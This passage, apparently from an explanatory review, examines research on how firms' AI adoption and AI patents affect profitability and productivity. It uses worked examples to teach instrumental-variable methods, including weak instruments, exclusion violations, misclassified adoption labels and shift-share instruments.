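Ren, Feng and Xiao, in *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, argue that the effect on profit depends on how much a firm invests. They studied Chinese listed firms using four measures of AI adoption: AI assets recorded in the accounts, AI keywords in annual reports, a language model's scores of those reports, and the share of new hires who work on AI. Their main outcome is the risk that a firm will default on its debts, but they also estimated the effect on return on assets (ROA).

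Ren and colleagues split each firm's AI investment into a market-driven part, which is the amount predicted from the average investment of all firms, and a firm-specific part, which is the remainder. They treat the market-driven part as a benchmark. Higher market-driven investment was associated with higher cash flow, measured by ROA and by cash flow relative to assets, while higher firm-specific investment was associated with lower cash flow. They conclude that AI investment beyond the benchmark erodes profitability.

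The regression does not show that the harm begins at the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 1% of sales. A firm that invests 3% has a firm-specific part of +2 points, and one that invests 0.5% has −0.5 points. If the coefficient on this part is negative, the regression predicts a lower ROA for the first firm than for a firm at the benchmark, and a higher ROA for the second. To find out whether only investment above the benchmark is harmful, researchers would have to estimate separate effects above and below it.

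The positive result for market-driven investment is also hard to interpret. This part of investment depends on the market average, so it is the same for every firm in a given year. Its coefficient comes from comparing years when the whole market invested more in AI with years when it invested less. Economic growth, interest rates or government policy could have changed profits between those years.

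The negative result for firm-specific investment could be due to selection. Ren and colleagues found that firms with a higher tolerance for risk and firms in highly competitive industries invest more beyond the benchmark. Strong competition lowers profits whether or not a firm uses AI, and failed risky projects can too. Firm fixed effects remove these differences only if they are constant over time. Ren and colleagues report that their results for default risk withstand several tests for endogeneity, but those tests are weaker evidence about ROA.

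### Firms that produce AI

Firms that invent AI can patent it and stop competitors from using it, so if AI raises profits, these firms should be well placed to benefit. Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues (2023), in *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?*, tested this with three decades of data on the AI patents of listed US firms.

Ordinary regressions showed no significant effect of AI patents on return on assets (ROA). The study then used an instrument that combines R&D tax credits with how strongly AI affects the kinds of work done in the firm's industry and its customers' industries. With this instrument, a 10% increase in AI patents raises ROA by 0.7 percentage points the following year. The effect roughly halves each year and is no longer significant by the second year.

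Ahmadi and colleagues describe this gain as small because it is about 2.5% of the standard deviation of ROA. A firm with an ROA of 8% would notice it, but it would not last. The gain came mainly from firms that already had many AI patents relative to their other patents, which suggests that firms need experience to profit from their inventions.

The effect on risk was larger and lasted longer. A 10% increase in AI patents reduced the volatility of ROA by about 7%, and the reduction lasted at least five years. AI production could therefore make a firm more valuable to investors by steadying its profits, even if it hardly changes their average level. Ahmadi and colleagues found no effect on employment or overall firm size. Profit per employee rose briefly, but if headcount did not change, this is largely the same profit gain measured differently.

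The main threat to these estimates is that industries more exposed to AI may earn more from R&D for other reasons. If software firms generally profit more from R&D than food producers do, the instrumented estimate of AI patents' effect could include that difference. Ahmadi and colleagues address this with tests, including one that lets the effect of R&D vary between industries.

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) gives a similar result for profit but a stronger one for productivity. Each additional AI device that its model predicts for a firm is associated with labour productivity about 3% higher at small firms and 5% higher across the full sample. Profit margins also appeared to rise significantly in the full sample and among large firms when the researchers estimated the model's equations one after another, but these gains were no longer significant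 when they estimated the equations jointly. The productivity gains remained under joint estimation.

The relationship between AI patents and profit may also not be a straight line. *Artificial intelligence capability and firm value* combines patents and accounts of US listed firms from 2000 to 2024, and finds that financial performance first rises with AI capability and then falls. The paper suggests that AI initially makes it cheaper to search for partners, write contracts and coordinate work, but that a wider range of AI projects is more complex and costly to protect. Yu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, but the two results are not directly comparable, because patents measure a firm's inventions while Yu and colleagues' scores measure how a firm describes its use of AI.

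### The estimates compared

The table compares the main studies. "Points" are percentage points, and "positive" or "negative" without a number indicates only the direction of the relationship.

| Study | Design | Profit outcome | Estimate | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500, firm and year effects | Net margin, non-technology firms | −2.7 points at pilot stage; +12.6 at deep integration | Very few firms at the top score, especially Moderna |
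| Rice and Guerrini | 1,296 matched adopters worldwide, Sun–Abraham | EBITDA margin | +0.6 points on average (not significant); +2.2 from late 2022 (10% level) | Restructuring at the time of adoption; failed pre-trend test for the later period |
| Kumari and colleagues | US listed firms, firm and time effects | ROA and ROE | +0.17 and +0.38 points per standard deviation of AI words | Word list covers much more than AI |
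| Liu and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for Quality Control in the Food Industry* | 194 Chinese food processors, fixed effects | ROA | Positive | Other modernisation at the same time |
| Yang and colleagues | Chinese A-share panel | Financial performance | Negative | Struggling firms may write more about AI |
| Ren and colleagues | Chinese listed firms, investment split into two parts | ROA and cash flow | Positive for market-driven investment; negative for firm-specific investment | Risk-taking and competition |
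| Ahmadi and colleagues | US producers of AI, instrumental variable | ROA | +0.7 points per 10% more AI patents, fading by the second year | Exposed industries may profit more from R&D for other reasons |

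## How does an instrumental variable work, and what must be true of it?

Fixed effects cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a new chief executive who arrives at the same time, but a lottery could. Suppose a cloud company randomly draws 1,000 winners from 2,000 listed firms and offers them a large discount on its AI service. Some winners ignore the offer and some losers pay full price, so the winners and the adopters are not the same group. But because the draw is random, winners and losers have similar managers, cash and prospects on average.

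The result of the draw is an instrument, a variable that affects whether firms adopt AI and is related to profit only through adoption. Firms that won are "exposed" to the instrument, and firms that lost are "unexposed".

### The Wald ratio

| | Exposed firms | Unexposed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Average ROA | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0.2 points |

The 0.2 points are the effect of being offered the discount, which economists call the reduced form. The effect of AI itself must be larger, because the offer changed the decisions of only 20 firms in every 100. If the other 80 earned what they would have earned anyway, those 20 account for the whole difference, so AI raised their ROA by an average of 1 point. This calculation is the Wald ratio:

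Effect of AI = (ROA of exposed − ROA of unexposed) ÷ (adoption rate of exposed − adoption rate of unexposed) = 0.2 ÷ 0.20 = 1 point

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes a real experiment of this kind, in which randomly chosen physicians received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. In the data he reports, 31% of patients whose physician got the letter were vaccinated, against 19% of the others, and 7.8% went to hospital for flu-related reasons, against 9.3%. The Wald ratio implies that vaccination cut hospital visits by about 12 percentage points among patients vaccinated because of the letter. A direct comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated patients shows no difference, since both groups had a rate of 8.5%. Perhaps patients at greater risk were more likely to get the vaccine, much as struggling firms might be more likely to adopt AI. However,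 the estimate is imprecise, and Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, report a confidence interval for this experiment that includes zero.

### Two-stage least squares

Most studies use a more general method, two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts each firm's adoption from the instrument, and the second relates ROA to predicted adoption:

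First stage: A_i = π₀ + π₁Z_i + v_i

Second stage: ROA_i = α + βÂ_i + e_i

Here Z_i is 1 for exposed firms and 0 for others, A_i is actual adoption and Â_i is the adoption predicted by the first stage. In the lottery, Â is 0.5 for every exposed firm and 0.3 for every unexposed one. ROA rises by 0.2 points as Â rises by 0.2, so β is 1 point, the same as the Wald ratio. The prediction depends only on a firm's lottery result, so it doesn't reflect the quality of the firm's managers.

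Two-stage least squares also works with several instruments, or with one that takes many values, such as distance to a university. Researchers can add control variables and fixed effects, which must appear in both stages.

Using an instrument makes the estimate less precise. In a simple model, the standard error is 1 ÷ √R² times as large as in an ordinary regression, where R² is the share of the variation in adoption that the instrument explains. The lottery explains about 4%, which makes the standard error nearly five times as large. If ROA has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across firms, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points. For an estimate of 1 point to be statistically significant, the lottery would need about 19,000 firms in each group, which is more than Rice and Guerrini's entire worldwide panel. Several years of data and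 controls for past ROA would reduce that number, but noise in profits is a serious problem even with a perfect instrument.

### The four assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires of the lottery | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Winning changes the chance of adopting AI | Yes, in the first stage |
| Independence | Winners and losers do not differ systematically in anything else that affects adoption or profit | Partly, by comparing their traits before the draw |
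| Exclusion | Winning affects ROA only through adoption | Not directly |
| Monotonicity | No firm adopts AI if it loses but not if it wins | Not directly |

Imbens calls exclusion the most critical assumption and typically the most controversial. A random draw guarantees independence but not exclusion, a distinction Imbens and Angrist (1994) also stress in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. If the cloud company gave winners free management consulting along with the discount, the draw would still be random, but the consulting could raise ROA at firms that never used AI.

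Monotonicity is plausible for a discount, since a lower price seldom puts a buyer off. It is less plausible when officials decide who receives support. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Suppose two officials award grants for AI, firms are randomly assigned between them, and official B approves more firms than official A. Monotonicity requires B to approve every firm that A would have approved. It fails if A favours manufacturers and B favours retailers, so that B rejects some manufacturers that A would have approved.

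The estimate can be badly wrong if being assigned to B leads some firms to adopt AI but stops others. Suppose that it leads 25% of firms to adopt AI and stops another 5%, and that AI would raise ROA by 1 point in the first group and by 5 points in the second. The difference in average ROA is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0, so the estimated effect is zero even though AI benefits every firm in both groups.

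Data can still sometimes contradict exclusion and monotonicity. Jiang and Ding set out conditions that must hold if all the assumptions do. In the lottery, for example, the assumptions imply that every firm that would use AI and lose money without the discount would also do so with it. The share of firms that both use AI and make a loss therefore cannot be lower among winners than among losers, apart from chance. If it is clearly lower, at least one assumption is wrong. Passing this check does not prove the assumptions right.

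### How a small leak becomes a large bias

Even the simple discount violates exclusion. The 30% of firms that would have bought AI anyway now pay less for it. If this saves each of them a third of 1% of its assets a year, average ROA among exposed firms rises by 0.1 points without any change in who uses AI. Half of the 0.2-point difference is then a direct effect of the lottery, and so is half of the estimate:

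Estimate → β + (direct effect ÷ first stage) = 0.5 + (0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 1 point

The bias is 0.5 points, as large as the true effect. It is five times the leak because calculating the effect involves dividing by a small first stage. The next table shows the bias from the same leak when the instrument has a weaker effect on adoption.

| Difference in adoption | Bias from a direct effect of 0.1 points |
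|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| 10 percentage points | 1 point |
| 5 percentage points | 2 points |
| 2 percentage points | 5 points |

A larger sample does not help, since the data show only the instrument's total effect on ROA. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (Lee, 2026) builds on earlier work in which researchers state how large a direct effect they consider possible and then report every effect of the treatment consistent with it. If the lottery might have changed ROA directly by up to 0.1 points in either direction, the effect of AI could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, before allowing for sampling error. A direct effect of 0.2 points would explain the whole result even if AI had no effect.

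Published work shows signs of this problem. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 articles. The instrumented estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 97% of the designs, and at least five times as large in 34%. This is surprising, because researchers mostly use instruments when they suspect that the ordinary estimate is too large. Among the non-experimental studies, the gap was widest where the first stage was weakest, a pattern almost absent from the experiments. Lal and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because instruments fail exclusion or independence and weak first stages magnify the resulting error, although selective publication may also contribute.

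If better firms adopt AI sooner, a valid instrument should usually give a smaller estimate of AI's effect on ROA than an ordinary regression does. A larger estimate is a reason to check whether the instrument is linked to ROA other than through AI adoption. It doesn't prove that such a link exists, because the two methods also estimate the effect for different firms and are affected differently by errors in classifying which firms use AI.

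### Which firms the estimate describes

If monotonicity holds, the lottery divides firms into three groups. Of the firms without the discount, 30% use AI, and they would have used it with the discount too. Of the firms with the discount, 50% don't use AI, and they would not have used it without the discount either. The remaining 20% are compliers, which adopt AI only if they win the discount. The effects in the last column are invented for illustration.

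| Group | Share of firms | AI if exposed | AI if unexposed | Effect of AI on ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 30% | Yes | Yes | +3 points |
| Compliers | 20% | Yes | No | +1 point |
| Never adopt | 50% | No | No | −1 point |

Only the compliers' decisions depend on the lottery, so if exclusion holds, the Wald ratio equals their average effect, 1 point, whatever the effects in the other two groups. Imbens and Angrist call this the local average treatment effect. It differs from the average effect across all firms (0.6 points here) and the average effect on firms that use AI (2.5 points). Researchers can estimate how many compliers there are but cannot tell which firms they are, because a winner that uses AI might have adopted it without winning.

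Compliers are firms that would adopt AI with the discount but not without it. The most advanced users of AI are unlikely to be among them, because a firm that has built its strategy around AI would probably have adopted it at full price. The lottery therefore can't confirm or refute a claim about deep integration, such as Yu and colleagues' estimate of a 12.6-point effect on net margin. It is better evidence on whether subsidizing hesitant firms would raise their profits.

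Different instruments also have different compliers. A discount might mainly lead small firms to buy a subscription, while a nearby university that trains AI specialists might lead large firms to build their own systems. The two estimates could be very different and both be correct.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if its effect on adoption is small relative to the noise in the data. The usual measure is the first-stage F statistic. With a single instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the coefficient π₁ to its standard error. In the lottery, F is about 87 with 1,000 firms in each group, but would be about 9 with 100 in each.

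A weak instrument, one that barely affects adoption, brings back part of the bias it was supposed to remove. In any sample, winners will by chance be slightly better or worse managed than losers. If they are better managed, they will adopt more AI and earn more even without the discount. This hardly matters when the discount has a large effect on adoption. But when the effect is almost zero, the chance difference in management explains much of the gap between winners and losers in both adoption and earnings, so the estimate moves towards the ordinary regression's.

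Keane and Neal (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* that the same coincidence also enlarges the measured first stage, which shrinks the standard error. The estimate therefore looks most precise in the samples where selection distorts it most. When better firms adopt AI sooner, a standard t-test is too likely to find a benefit that doesn't exist and has little power to detect harm.

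For two decades, most researchers considered an instrument strong enough if F exceeded 10, a rule that the economists Douglas Staiger and James Stock proposed in 1997. Even when an instrument meets this rule, a test that should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time may do so up to 15% of the time under the rule's assumptions.

Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* that, with one instrument, a true 5% test requires either an F above 104.7 or, if researchers keep the threshold of 10, a critical value for the t-statistic of 3.43 instead of 1.96. In the lottery, an F of 10 requires about 115 firms in each group, and an F of 104.7 requires about 1,200. They applied both corrections to 57 papers in the *American Economic Review*, and under either one, at least half of the results that had passed the usual tests lost statistical significance. Their preferred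 method, tF, raises the critical value gradually as F falls, and almost four-fifths of the results remained significant under it.

These corrections guard against the worst case, in which the unobserved causes of adoption and of the outcome are almost perfectly correlated. Angrist and Kolesár (2021) argue in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* that such a high correlation is rare. With one instrument, the ordinary test rejects too often only if the correlation exceeds 0.565, and in the three well-known studies they examined it never exceeded 0.47. They also warn against discarding results with a low F, because the results that remain are more biased.

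Their approximation suggests that the correlation would usually be low for ROA, because profits vary so much for other reasons. In the earlier example of good and weak firms, selection created a false gain of 2.5 points. If ROA has a standard deviation of 10 points and 40% of firms use AI, that gain implies a correlation of only about 0.12. The approximation assumes that control variables explain little, so a researcher using firm fixed effects would have to recalculate the correlation from the remaining variation.

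Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by using the Anderson–Rubin test, which is valid however weak the instrument is. To test whether AI raises ROA by 3 points, for example, a researcher subtracts 3 points from the ROA of every firm that uses AI and compares the lottery groups again. Exposed firms now average 5.5% and unexposed firms 5.9%. If chance could easily produce that gap, 3 points stays in the confidence interval. To test for an effect of zero, the researcher subtracts nothing and checks whether the original difference of 0.2 points is significant. Angrist and Kolesár find it hard to imagine a convincing instrumental-variable result when that original difference is not significant.

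The test's intervals are longer than conventional ones, and they become infinite when F is below about 4. But Li (2025) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* that they are typically shorter than tF intervals. In a later version of their guide, Keane and Neal (2024) recommend the test even for strong instruments. This seems right for studies of AI and profit, because the t-test's false positives would mostly be in the same direction as the selection bias. Keane and Neal also find that when F is between 10 and 20, the ordinary estimate has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the instrumented one.

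F can be misleading when many firms share the same value of the instrument. If all firms in a region have the same access to AI graduates, 2,000 firms in 20 regions provide far less information than 2,000 firms whose access varies independently. A researcher who treats the firms as independent will overstate F. Lal and colleagues found this mistake in political science, and 12 of the 70 designs they reviewed did not report F at all.

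### What overidentification tests can detect

A researcher with more instruments than the model needs can test whether they imply the same effect of AI. The Sargan test first estimates that effect using all the instruments together, then regresses the unexplained part of ROA on the instruments. The test statistic is the number of observations multiplied by the R² of that regression, as *Optimal Instrument Selection using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2018) explains. A large value suggests that at least one instrument is invalid, but does not identify which. The test cannot be run with a single instrument because there is no other instrument to compare it with.

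Different instruments can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Suppose the cloud company runs a second lottery, this time for free AI training, and the true effect of AI on ROA is 0.5 points. If both lotteries also affect ROA directly, their estimates can both miss the true effect by a similar amount.

| Instrument | Effect on adoption | Direct effect on ROA | Total effect on ROA | Estimated effect of AI |
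|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 20 points | 0.10 points | 0.20 points | 1 point |
| Training | 10 points | 0.05 points | 0.10 points | 1 point |

An overidentification test compares the estimates from different instruments, so it can't detect a problem that biases them all in the same way. This is more likely when the instruments share a rationale. Two measures of local AI talent, for example, probably both affect profits through the same route other than AI adoption. Lal and colleagues add that the test often has too little power to detect real disagreement. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) warns that failing to reject the model doesn't prove it is correct.

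The test can also reject valid instruments. If firms that adopt AI because of the discount gain 1 point and firms that adopt it because of the training gain 3, the two estimates will differ even if both instruments are valid. The test cannot distinguish this from a failure of exclusion.

### Why an instrument does not repair adoption labels

Researchers often use instruments to correct measurement error, but this usually requires the error to be unrelated to the true value. Errors in a yes/no variable, such as AI adoption, cannot meet this condition. A researcher can only mistake an adopter for a non-adopter, or the reverse, so any error is negative for adopters and positive for non-adopters. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (Yanagi, 2018) shows that the standard instrumental-variable estimate is therefore wrong even in a very large sample.

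Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the firms in the lottery that use AI and 90% of those that don't. The measured adoption rate stays at 50% among exposed firms (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50) but rises from 30% to 34% among unexposed firms (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70), so the first stage shrinks from 20 points to 16. The difference in ROA is still 0.2 points because it doesn't depend on the labels, so the estimate rises from 1 point to 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25 points. In an ordinary comparison, such errors shrink the measured ROA gap between adopters and other firms.

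Jiang and Ding give the correction:

True effect = estimate × (share of adopters labelled correctly + share of non-adopters labelled correctly − 1)

Here that is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 point. Researchers who don't know these shares can only put limits on the effect. Jiang and Ding re-examined a medical trial in which the estimated effect was 13.1 percentage points. If researchers had misrecorded which operation some patients received, the true effect could have been as small as 7.4 points.

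The correction also assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the instrument. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) notes that this may not hold in practice. Suppose the cloud company encourages winners to publicise the partnership, and 20% of the winners that never use the service mention it in their annual reports. If all other labels are correct, measured adoption is 60% among exposed firms and 30% among unexposed ones, and the estimate falls to 0.67 points. Jiang and Ding show that in other cases the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

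### Why exclusion is hard to defend for profit

Researchers can estimate how an instrument affects AI adoption without assuming exclusion. If chance determines which firms have an AI research university nearby, and those firms adopt more AI, the university caused the difference, whether by supplying graduates, giving advice or making AI fashionable. To estimate the effect of AI on profit, researchers also have to rule out every way the university could affect profit other than through AI adoption.

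Many such routes exist, because anything that changes a firm's revenue or costs can change its profit. For a firm with revenue of 1,000 and assets of 800, the 0.2-point difference in ROA is only 1.6 of profit. The firm would make the same difference by charging 0.16% more, if volumes and costs stayed the same. A price difference that small would hardly affect whether a firm adopts AI.

An instrument based on local AI talent could affect profit other than through AI adoption. A university that trains AI specialists probably trains other good engineers too, and they may improve products that have nothing to do with AI. Employers may also have to pay more in such places, which lowers profit, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Local demand could also affect profit. Babina and colleagues found that AI hiring grew faster in areas with higher wages and more educated residents, who may also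 be better customers. Firm fixed effects would not remove the effect of a local boom that coincides with the spread of AI.

Competition causes a different problem, because the Wald ratio assumes that one firm's adoption does not affect another's profit. Suppose exposed firms use AI to win customers from unexposed ones, which raises the exposed group's average ROA by 0.1 points and lowers the unexposed group's by 0.1. The difference is still 0.2 and the estimate is still 1 point, but the compliers gained only 0.5 points. The other 0.5 comes from their rivals' losses, and if every firm adopted AI, even the compliers' gain might disappear. Imbens cites a job-training experiment in which the average effect changed substantially with the scale of the programme in the local labour market.

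Competition also matters when the instrument varies by region or industry, because it then affects a firm's rivals too. If they all adopt AI and cut prices, the estimate combines the benefit of a firm's own AI with the harm from its rivals' AI. The estimate could be close to zero even if any firm would profit from being the only one to adopt.

Researchers can look for some of these routes with a placebo test, which checks whether the instrument predicts profit where it could not have affected adoption. If firms near AI universities already had rising ROA before commercial AI was available, the instrument is linked to profit by a route other than adoption. Like a flat pre-trend, finding no such rise does not rule out a route that appeared at the same time as AI, such as a technology boom that raised both local spending and AI hiring.

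## Which instruments have been used for AI adoption, and do they hold up?

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of AI with instruments based on firms' links to universities, adoption by similar firms, firms' own past adoption, and AI research at nearby laboratories. Most of the estimates measure the effect on growth or productivity, and only a few measure the effect on profit.

### Graduates of universities strong in AI

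In the 2010s, a firm that wanted to use machine learning usually needed specialists, who were scarce. Babina and colleagues reasoned that firms recruit most easily from universities where many of their employees studied. Firms with ties to universities strong in AI research therefore had better access to AI graduates when commercial interest took off around 2012. The instrument measures these ties in 2010:

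Z_i = Σ_u s_iu × AIstrong_u

Here s_iu is the share of firm i's technical staff in 2010 who had graduated from university u. AIstrong_u is 1 if the university was already strong in AI research and 0 otherwise. A university generally had to be in the top 5% by number of AI researchers in at least one year from 2005 to 2009 to count as strong. If 20% of a firm's technical staff graduated from Carnegie Mellon, 10% from Stanford and the rest from universities without strong AI research, Z is 0.3.

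The data support this reasoning. In 2012, fewer than 0.5% of new graduates went into AI jobs, both at universities strong in AI and at the others. By 2018, the share had tripled to about 1.5% at the universities strong in AI but was still under 0.5% at the others. Firms also recruit from different universities. The average firm hires 44% of its new graduates from just five universities, although the five largest universities produce only about 7% of all graduates.

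These universities might also help employers in ways unrelated to AI. Many are strong in computer science generally, and some are prestigious enough to attract firms that would have grown anyway. Babina and colleagues therefore control for two similar measures:

Σ_u s_iu × CSstrong_u and Σ_u s_iu × Top10_u

CSstrong_u is the share of a university's researchers who worked on computer science other than AI before 2010. Top10_u is 1 for the ten highest universities in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. With these controls, the estimate compares firms that recruited from equally strong computer science departments and equally prestigious universities but had different access to AI graduates. Prestige and AI strength overlap only partly, since a quarter of the universities strong in AI rank in the top 20.

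The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI staff between 2010 and 2018 affected growth over the same period at listed US firms outside the technology sector. The figures are changes in logarithms, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Ordinary estimate | Instrumented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.195 (0.069) | 0.317 (0.152) |
| Employment | 0.181 (0.086) | 0.330 (0.163) |
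| Market value | 0.223 (0.086) | 0.360 (0.184) |

A change of 0.317 in log sales is an increase of about 37% over eight years, or 4% a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 85%, and does not differ significantly from the ordinary least squares estimate. The first-stage F is 18.7, above the old threshold of 10. But the estimate has a t-statistic of only 2.1, so it would probably not be significant under Lee, McCrary and colleagues' tF method, which requires a higher t-statistic when F is this low.

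### Were these firms growing faster anyway?

Babina and colleagues found that firms with more ties to universities strong in AI were not already growing faster before 2010. Firms with one standard deviation more of such ties had log sales growth 0.032 lower between 2000 and 2008 (standard error 0.040).

In the first stage, one standard deviation more exposure raises the growth in AI staff by 0.464 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 0.317 gives a difference of about 0.147 in sales growth between more and less exposed firms after 2010. The test's confidence interval for the years before 2010 extends only to 0.046, so a lasting growth advantage from that period could explain at most about a third of the later difference.

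However, the test can't detect an advantage that began after 2010. Such an advantage could come from a firm's location, because firms hire 38% of their new graduates from universities in their own state. When Babina and colleagues compared only firms in the same state, the estimate for sales fell from 0.467 to 0.317, so state-wide growth seems to have accounted for about a third of the larger estimate. A boom in one city could still affect the smaller estimate, since the controls for local wages and education date from 2010.

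Other checks are reassuring. The firms did not increase their hiring from these universities between 2005 and 2010, so they probably weren't preparing for the AI boom. The results also hold when Babina and colleagues leave out Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or the University of Illinois, the three with the most AI researchers.

Babina and colleagues rebuilt the instrument using only non-technical staff and obtained similar estimates, which suggests that a need for programmers did not create firms' ties to these universities. But the estimates could also be similar because graduates of these universities helped firms grow whatever they studied, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

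### Growth without measured efficiency

The same firms showed no gain in efficiency. In ordinary regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with a rise of 0.177 in the log cost of goods sold and 0.191 in log operating expenses, almost as much as the 0.195 rise in log sales. The coefficients for sales per worker (0.013) and total factor productivity (−0.003) were close to zero, and the instrumented productivity estimates were insignificant too.

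For a firm with sales of 1,000 and operating expenses of 850, the coefficients imply that sales grow to 1,215 and expenses to 1,029, so operating profit rises from 150 to 186. The operating margin rises only from 15.0% to 15.3%. The effect on return on assets (ROA) would depend on how much the firm's assets grew.

Babina and colleagues attribute the growth to new and improved products. AI investment was associated with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but no increase in patents on production processes. Sales did not rise until two to three years after firms hired AI staff, which fits the time needed to develop products. Babina and colleagues caution that their estimates do not isolate the return on hiring AI specialists, because launching products also requires other investment.

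These results concern machine learning between 2010 and 2018 and apply mostly to larger firms. In the ordinary regressions with the usual controls, AI investment had no relationship with sales growth among the smallest third of firms in each sector. Firms that can buy access to a finished model have less need for AI graduates, so the instrument would probably predict adoption less well today.

### Shift-share instruments

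Babina and colleagues' instrument has a structure that economists call shift-share. In general,

Z_i = Σ_k s_ik × g_k

where s_ik is firm i's initial share in category k and g_k is a change or trait that affects the whole category. Here the categories are universities. In other studies, they might be occupations or industries, with g_k measuring how much AI can do in each.

One way to justify a shift-share instrument is to argue that the initial shares are unrelated to other causes of later performance. Here, that means a firm's mix of graduates in 2010 must be unrelated to anything else that changed its sales after 2010. Another way is to argue that the changes are as good as random across many categories, which is difficult here because universities did not become strong in AI at random.

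Apart from AI adoption, the instrument is again most likely to affect ROA through graduates' other skills, such as cloud computing or online sales, which spread over the same period. Babina and colleagues' ordinary estimates changed little when they controlled for investment in other information technology, robots and data analytics. This makes it less likely that other skills affected the results for sales growth, but they did not run the same test for profit.

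Other shift-share instruments have similar problems. For example, the R&D tax credits in Ahmadi and colleagues' instrument also reduce a firm's tax bill and pay for research unrelated to AI, so they could affect ROA even if the firm had no AI patents.

Babina and colleagues may also understate the uncertainty in their estimates. Their standard errors allow for correlation between firms in the same industry, but not between firms in different industries that recruit from the same universities. Two firms that both recruit from Stanford, for example, have similar values of the instrument, and anything that makes Stanford graduates more valuable affects both.

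### The same instrument and a different result for productivity

Acharya and colleagues used Babina and colleagues' instrument with a different measure of adoption. They used records of the technology installed at company sites and dated each firm's adoption from its first AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. Adoption in their sample begins in 2016, and the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT.

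They used a control function, which suits outcomes such as patent counts better than two-stage least squares does. It works in two steps:

1. Estimate each firm's probability of adopting AI from its exposure to universities strong in AI. The residual measures how far the firm's actual decision departs from this prediction.
2. Regress the outcome on adoption and include the residual as a control.

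If good management leads a firm to adopt AI despite weak university ties, the firm will have a large residual in the first step. Including that residual in the second step therefore removes the part of adoption related to management. This works only if the instrument is valid and the first step models adoption correctly.

The positive effects on the number and quality of patents remained under this method. In the main difference-in-differences analysis, adopters had 19% more patents than other firms three years after adoption.

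But the instrumented analysis can't use firm fixed effects, because the instrument keeps its 2010 value throughout and they would absorb it. Acharya and colleagues used industry effects instead, which don't remove lasting differences between firms in the same industry. They controlled for ties to the top ten universities but not for ties to universities strong in computer science. This omission could matter a lot for patents, because good engineers file patents whether or not their employer uses AI.

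Acharya and colleagues also report a first-stage chi-squared statistic of 542 as evidence that the instrument is strong. In this kind of model, the usual statistic tests all the explanatory variables together, so it may be weak evidence of the instrument's own strength. The instrument's coefficient is significant at the 1% level, which is better evidence.

Acharya and colleagues' result for productivity differs from Babina and colleagues'. Adopters' total factor productivity rose by about 8.9% relative to non-adopters, with no significant change in employment or physical capital. Acharya and colleagues report that this difference-in-differences estimate is robust to the control function. Part of the gap reflects a decline among non-adopters, possibly because they lost business to adopters.

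Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Babina and colleagues measured productivity from revenue and excluded technology firms, while Acharya and colleagues used value added and included any non-financial firm with a patent. Hiring more AI specialists is also a different kind of adoption from installing software for the first time. The same instrument can therefore produce different results in two studies even if it is valid in both.

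Acharya and colleagues did not estimate ROA, but they found no significant change in operating expenses as a share of sales. Those expenses exclude depreciation, so this share is 100% minus the EBITDA margin, which means adopters' EBITDA margins did not change significantly either. ROA could still have risen if adopters sold more with the same assets.

### Adoption by similar US firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI adoption rate of similar US firms as the instrument for each European Union (EU) firm's adoption. The data combine a European Investment Bank survey with company accounts and cover more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US. The study estimates that AI raises labour productivity by 4% and has no adverse effect on employment in the short run.

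The method depends on which US firms count as similar. Aldasoro and colleagues matched firms on sector, size, innovation, investment, management and use of external finance. This probably makes the US adoption rate a better predictor of an EU firm's adoption. But several of these traits also raise productivity without AI, so the instrument may partly reflect firm quality.

Suppose there are 100 well-managed and 100 badly managed EU firms, and AI has no effect on productivity. The well-managed firms are 5% more productive, and 45 of them use AI, compared with 25 of the badly managed firms. In the US, 60% of well-managed firms and 30% of badly managed firms use AI.

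| | Well-managed EU firms | Badly managed EU firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument (US adoption rate) | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| EU adoption rate | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Productivity relative to badly managed firms | +5% | 0 | 5% |

Simply comparing EU adopters with non-adopters gives a false productivity gain of only 1.1%, because management quality differs only partly between the two groups. The instrument gives a false gain of 25% (5% ÷ 0.20), because it sorts firms entirely by management quality and the estimate divides the whole 5% productivity gap by the 20-point difference in adoption.

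Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports the researchers' defence that, because US firms operate under different institutions and regulations, their AI adoption should reflect how useful AI is for a certain type of firm rather than conditions in Europe.

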